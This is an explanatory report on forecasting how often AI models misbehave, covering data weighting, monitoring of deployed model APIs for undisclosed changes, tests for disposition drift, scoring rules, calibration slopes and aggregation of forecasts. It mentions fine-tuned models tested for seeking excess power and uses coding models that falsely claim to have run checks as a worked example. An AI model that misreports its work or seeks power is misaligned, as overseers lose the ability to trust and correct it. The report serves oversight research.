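Using all the data equally works best if nothing has changed, and gradually giving older data less weight works best after the rise. Using only the latest quarter is worst in every case because it contains so few incidents. With thousands of incidents a quarter, chance would matter much less, and the latest quarter could be the best guide.

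The choice matters less once the forecaster includes comparable developers. Adding their 2 incidents in 4 quarters gives 0.78 incidents per quarter for the whole record, 1.00 for the latest quarter and 0.89 for gradual forgetting. All three are well below the 1.5 from the Bayesian comparison with a 10 per cent prior, which allowed for the possibility that the developer had become unlike its peers.

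Age is a poor guide when behaviour changes mainly at releases. The forecaster can then give the current model's record full weight and reduce the weight of its predecessor's. In about half of the comparisons between OpenAI's successive GPT-5 models, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If changes in the logarithm of the rate follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. An old record with n failures is then worth roughly

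1 / (1/n + 0.6²)

failures from the new model. However large n is, the result can't exceed about 3. (The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because sampling error exaggerated the measured changes.) A predecessor's 300 failures in a million conversations would be worth only 3 or so failures in about 9,000 conversations with the new model.

A small record loses less of its weight than a large one when the developer releases a new model. If the developer had released one just before the burst, and incidents vary between models as much as disallowed content does, last year's 2 incidents in 4 quarters would count as 1.2 incidents in 2.3 quarters. The estimate from the developer's own record would rise from 1.0 to only about 1.25.

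### When people overreact to signs of change

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how people judge such changes without doing the calculations. Forty participants saw a series of ten balls drawn from a mostly red urn, which the computer might replace with a mostly blue one at any point. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, and how different the urns were. The most similar urns were 60 and 40 per cent red, and the most different were 90 and 10 per cent red. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and more accurate estimates earned more money.

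Massey and Wu expected people to focus on the balls and neglect the conditions that produced them. People would then overreact in stable, noisy settings, where a blue ball is weak evidence of a switch, and underreact in unstable settings with clear signals. They were predicting how reactions would differ between settings, and in this experiment people underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, the typical estimate rose by 12 percentage points when it should have risen by 23. In the most stable and noisy setting, it rose by 2 points when it should have risen by 6. The shortfall in the unstable setting was larger in points but smaller as a share of the correct change.

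A choice experiment gave clearer results. Fifty participants predicted the colour of the next ball, so they should have started predicting blue once the probability that the balls were coming from the blue urn passed 50 per cent. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, they first predicted blue when the correct probability averaged only 11 per cent. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, they waited until it averaged 90 per cent. Overall, they changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have.

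In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that practice improved change detection significantly in some of 12 settings and hardly at all in others. The difference depended partly on how consistent the feedback was.

People overreact to weak evidence, and incident counts are noisy, so they will probably make too much of a bad quarter at a developer that has changed little. They may underreact when a company has just replaced its model and a large, well-designed test shows a higher failure rate. Unlike the participants, forecasters also have to estimate how often rates change.

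### Monitoring models in use

Outsiders can cheaply check whether a model has changed at all. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its answer. They compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

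More than four months of monitoring found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of about one every 14 months for each endpoint monitored. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown, because the providers contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

Most endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead use prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one the model produces. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's text output. To show why such checks are useful, they cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's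 answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

An alarm from either method doesn't show whether a model has become more or less safe, so it is a reason to retest the model. Behavioural tests can show this, but they need many more answers from the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions, and found that GPT-5's behaviour through the same interface changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. With only two test dates, we can't tell whether the change was sudden or gradual.

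Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a behavioural change a test can detect. He first compared each model with itself to see how much its results varied by chance. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether they would seek more power or resources than a task needed. With 30 questions in six wordings each, he could usually detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always answered well. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points.

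The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering, a setting that operators often change. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, one model's rate of good answers fell by 30 points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 points, well within what chance could produce, with reasoning on. A monitor that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change, and users would have encountered it as soon as an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

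## Scoring forecasts and correcting their spread

A forecaster can check whether her forecasts are too extreme by comparing past ones with what happened. If rates moved, on average, only half as far as she predicted, she should halve the next change she predicts. Averages of several people's forecasts tend to be too cautious, so they often need to be made more extreme.

### Three ways to score a miss

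The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

If a forecaster gives an incident a 1 per cent chance and it happens, her Brier score is 0.98 and her log score is 4.6. With a forecast of 0.1 per cent, the scores would be 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score barely differs between the two forecasts because it can't exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit.

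The multiplicative error of a rate forecast is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. Suppose a model gives bad answers in 30 of every 100,000 conversations. The table scores three forecasts of that rate. The Brier and log columns show how much worse each forecast's average score per conversation is than a perfect forecast's.

| Forecast per 100,000 | Absolute error, percentage points | Brier score | Log score | Multiplicative error |
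|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.02% worse | 15% worse | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 2.4% worse | 74% worse | 10 |

Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day, and a forecaster expects bad answers in 0.003 per cent of them when the true rate is 0.03 per cent. Users get 3,000 bad answers a day instead of the expected 300, yet the error is only 0.027 percentage points, far smaller than the error in forecasting 40 per cent for something that happens 44 per cent of the time. The log score shows the tenfold miss much more clearly than the Brier score does. However, for the same true rate, it penalises a tenfold overestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, even though underestimating is usually more dangerous.

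Multiplicative error treats the two alike, but it becomes unreliable when the outcome is based on a small count. If samples contain four bad answers on average, even a perfect forecast will look wrong by a factor of two or more 29 per cent of the time.

### Baselines, and forecasts fixed in advance

A score means little until the forecaster compares it with that of a simple rule. The usual measure is

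skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

If a developer has an incident in 4 per cent of months, someone who forecasts "4 per cent" every month would get a Brier score of 0.038. A forecaster who scores 0.040 therefore has slightly negative skill, even though that score is close to 0, the perfect score.

Simple forecasting rules are often hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. Individual participants did much better than members of the public, but failed to beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which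 suited both rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the forecast of no change.

The forecaster should also write down the forecast, sample, grader, baseline and scoring rule before she sees any outcomes, as OpenAI's researchers did when they preregistered their test of deployment simulation. If she can choose afterwards among five independent ways to score a worthless method, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will favour it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Similarly, if she later switches to a grader that flags twice as many answers, a forecast that was exactly right will appear to be off by a factor of two.

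### The calibration slope

Suppose a tester forecasts how often each of ten new coding models will falsely claim to have run a check. The table gives the predicted and actual changes in this rate from each model's predecessor, in percentage points.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | +2 | −3 | +4 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +3 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
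| Actual | +1 | −2 | +5 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

The calibration slope is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when she plots actual changes against predicted ones. Both rows average zero here, so it is

sum of (predicted × actual) / sum of predicted² = 34 / 68 = 0.5

If a forecaster regresses actual changes on her predicted changes, a slope of 1 means that her predictions were the right size on average. A slope below 1 means that they were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they were too cautious. With a slope of 0.5, a predicted rise from 10 to 14 per cent is corrected to a rise from 10 to 12 per cent. For rare behaviours, she should use the logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the old one, because differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful at such low rates.

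Her forecasts had a total squared error of 52, the same as a forecast of no change. With hindsight, halving them all would have reduced the error to 35. When the changes average zero, forecasts with a slope of one half always tie with a forecast of no change, and those with a lower slope do worse, even if they contain useful information. That may be why deployment simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall.

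For probabilities, the forecaster estimates the slope on log-odds, then raises the odds of her next forecast to the power of the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (3 to 1).

### Shrinking the correction

Ten forecasts give only a rough slope. The actual changes scattered around the fitted line by about 2.1 points, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.25 and a 95 per cent range from −0.08 to 1.08. That range includes both 0, which would mean the tester's forecasts are useless, and 1, which would mean they need no correction. She would need about 65 forecasts of the same kind to know the slope to within 0.2.

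She should therefore shrink the slope as she would any other noisy measurement. Suppose comparable testers have slopes that average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Her own estimate is about as uncertain, so she weights it equally with that average and uses 0.65. The predicted rise of 4 points becomes 2.6 instead of 2. A tester who knows nothing about other people's slopes could shrink hers towards 1, which makes the correction smaller until she has more evidence.

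The tester can also easily estimate the slope from the wrong cases. If she looks only at the releases whose rates changed most, her forecasts will probably seem too cautious even if they are well calibrated, because luck contributed to many of those large changes. She has to include every forecast she made or select forecasts based on what she predicted.

### Why averages are often too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, correct the average probability p from a group with the formula

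t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This again raises the odds to a power, but here the exponent a is usually above 1. With a = 2.5, an average of 60 per cent becomes 73 per cent and an average of 70 per cent becomes 89 per cent.

One reason for the correction is that probabilities can't go above 100 per cent. Suppose the best available estimate is 90 per cent and two people miss it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale. One might say 98.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent, but the average of their answers is only 77 per cent. The median of a large group avoids this problem if errors in each direction are equally likely.

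The other reason, which applies to the median too, is that each forecaster may have evidence that the others lack. Sensible forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence move their forecasts towards 50 per cent. If three people start from even odds and each has separate evidence that justifies 60 per cent, their average and median are both 60 per cent, although all the evidence together justifies 77 per cent.

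Baron and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts for 80 questions about international events, each with two possible answers. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

| Group and average used | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
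| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. Medians needed less correction than means, and forecasts from people who thought they knew more needed less correction than those from people who thought they knew little. But the researchers fitted each value of a to the same questions they used to measure the gain, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

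Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the log-odds instead of the probabilities, then multiply the result by a factor *a*. Forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 per cent have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives combined odds of 2.41, or 71 per cent, and setting *a* = 2 raises the forecast to 85 per cent. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the method beat several common ways of combining forecasts. *Aggregating forecasts* notes that it did so even though its statistical assumptions were wrong for that data. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that anyone who uses the method is free to choose *a*.

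### Extreme compared with what

Both formulas push forecasts away from 50 per cent, which can be the wrong direction for a rare event. Suppose 10 per cent of comparable developers have a serious incident in a given half-year, and two analysts with separate evidence about one developer each put its chance at 20 per cent. Each analyst's evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.25, so the combined evidence gives odds of 0.56 to 1, or 36 per cent. The formula from Baron and colleagues, with a = 2.5, would lower the average from 20 per cent to 3 per cent.

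In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) therefore measure extremeness from the base rate. They point out that each expert's forecast already includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts counts it twice. When the experts have separate evidence, removing the extra weight usually makes the combined forecast more extreme. When they share evidence, the combined forecast should move less, and sometimes be less extreme than the average. If both analysts had read the same news reports, the right combined forecast would be 20 per cent.

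### Which correction a forecast needs

The two corrections can lead to the same answer. Suppose comparable models fail 5 per cent of the time, and three testers separately try a new model. Each tester's impression is that it fails 9 per cent of the time, and each impression has a reliability of 0.5. One tester alone should forecast 7 per cent. The average of three independent impressions has a reliability of 0.75, so the three together should forecast 8 per cent.

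If the testers report their raw impressions, the average of 9 per cent is too high. If each has already shrunk her impression, perhaps with the five-step correction, the average of 7 per cent is too low, unless all three used the same prompts and made the same errors. In that case they provide no more evidence than one tester, and 7 per cent is right.

Someone combining forecasts should therefore ask the testers whether they have already allowed for the base rate and what evidence they share. Any track record she relies on should be for the forecast she will use, because individual testers can have slopes well below 1 while their average has a slope above 1. Baron and colleagues also found some groups for which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the members' original judgements were much too extreme.

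### Prediction evaluations

Chan proposes that regulators also score a developer's forecasts before release, using what he calls prediction evaluations. The regulator uses the developer's submitted test results to build a new set of tests, on the same kind of task but with more varied inputs. In a monitored setting where nobody can run the new tests, the developer reads a detailed description of them and predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and the regulator might ask for more testing or delay the release.

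Chan's example treats 50 per cent accuracy as chance, but if the model succeeds at 95 per cent of the tests, a developer that always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding the model. His other suggested standard avoids this by requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the regulator asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, it could also calculate a calibration slope.

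A regulator could penalise overestimates of a model's safety more heavily than underestimates, but developers would then have a reason to predict the worst every time. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers that are consistently too pessimistic.

He is unsure whether the exercise is worth doing. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them, and if nobody can predict test results well, scoring each developer separately would reveal little. OpenAI's test of deployment simulation was broadly similar, but the company chose the questions and marked the answers itself.

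### How forecasts of AI have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 participants underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
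| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average log score is 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters. The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

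More recent surveys also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the best score that any model would reach in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent by solving 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's accuracy on similar problems is 12 to 62 per cent. The 2026 forecast was still too low, because it was a forecast of the best score reached. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

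In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with a measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The forecasts could still prove correct, but most of the increase they predicted for the year had happened by 8 May.

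These experts underestimated how far AI would advance. The superforecasters were also too confident, since they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance. Moving such probabilities further from 50 per cent would make them worse. The forecasts need to shift towards faster progress, with wider ranges. How far to shift them is uncertain, because the four misses in 2022 had much the same cause and so provide little more evidence than one would. The misses also concern what models can do, so they don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate how often models misbehave.

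Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models' Brier scores seemed better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a similar gap on questions taken from prediction markets, with scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. It also reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

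None of these scores shows whether the language models' forecasts were too extreme or too cautious. If an event happens 70 per cent of the time, forecasts of 90 per cent and 50 per cent have the same expected Brier score. Correcting a language model's forecasts requires calculating the slope from its individual probabilities and the outcomes.
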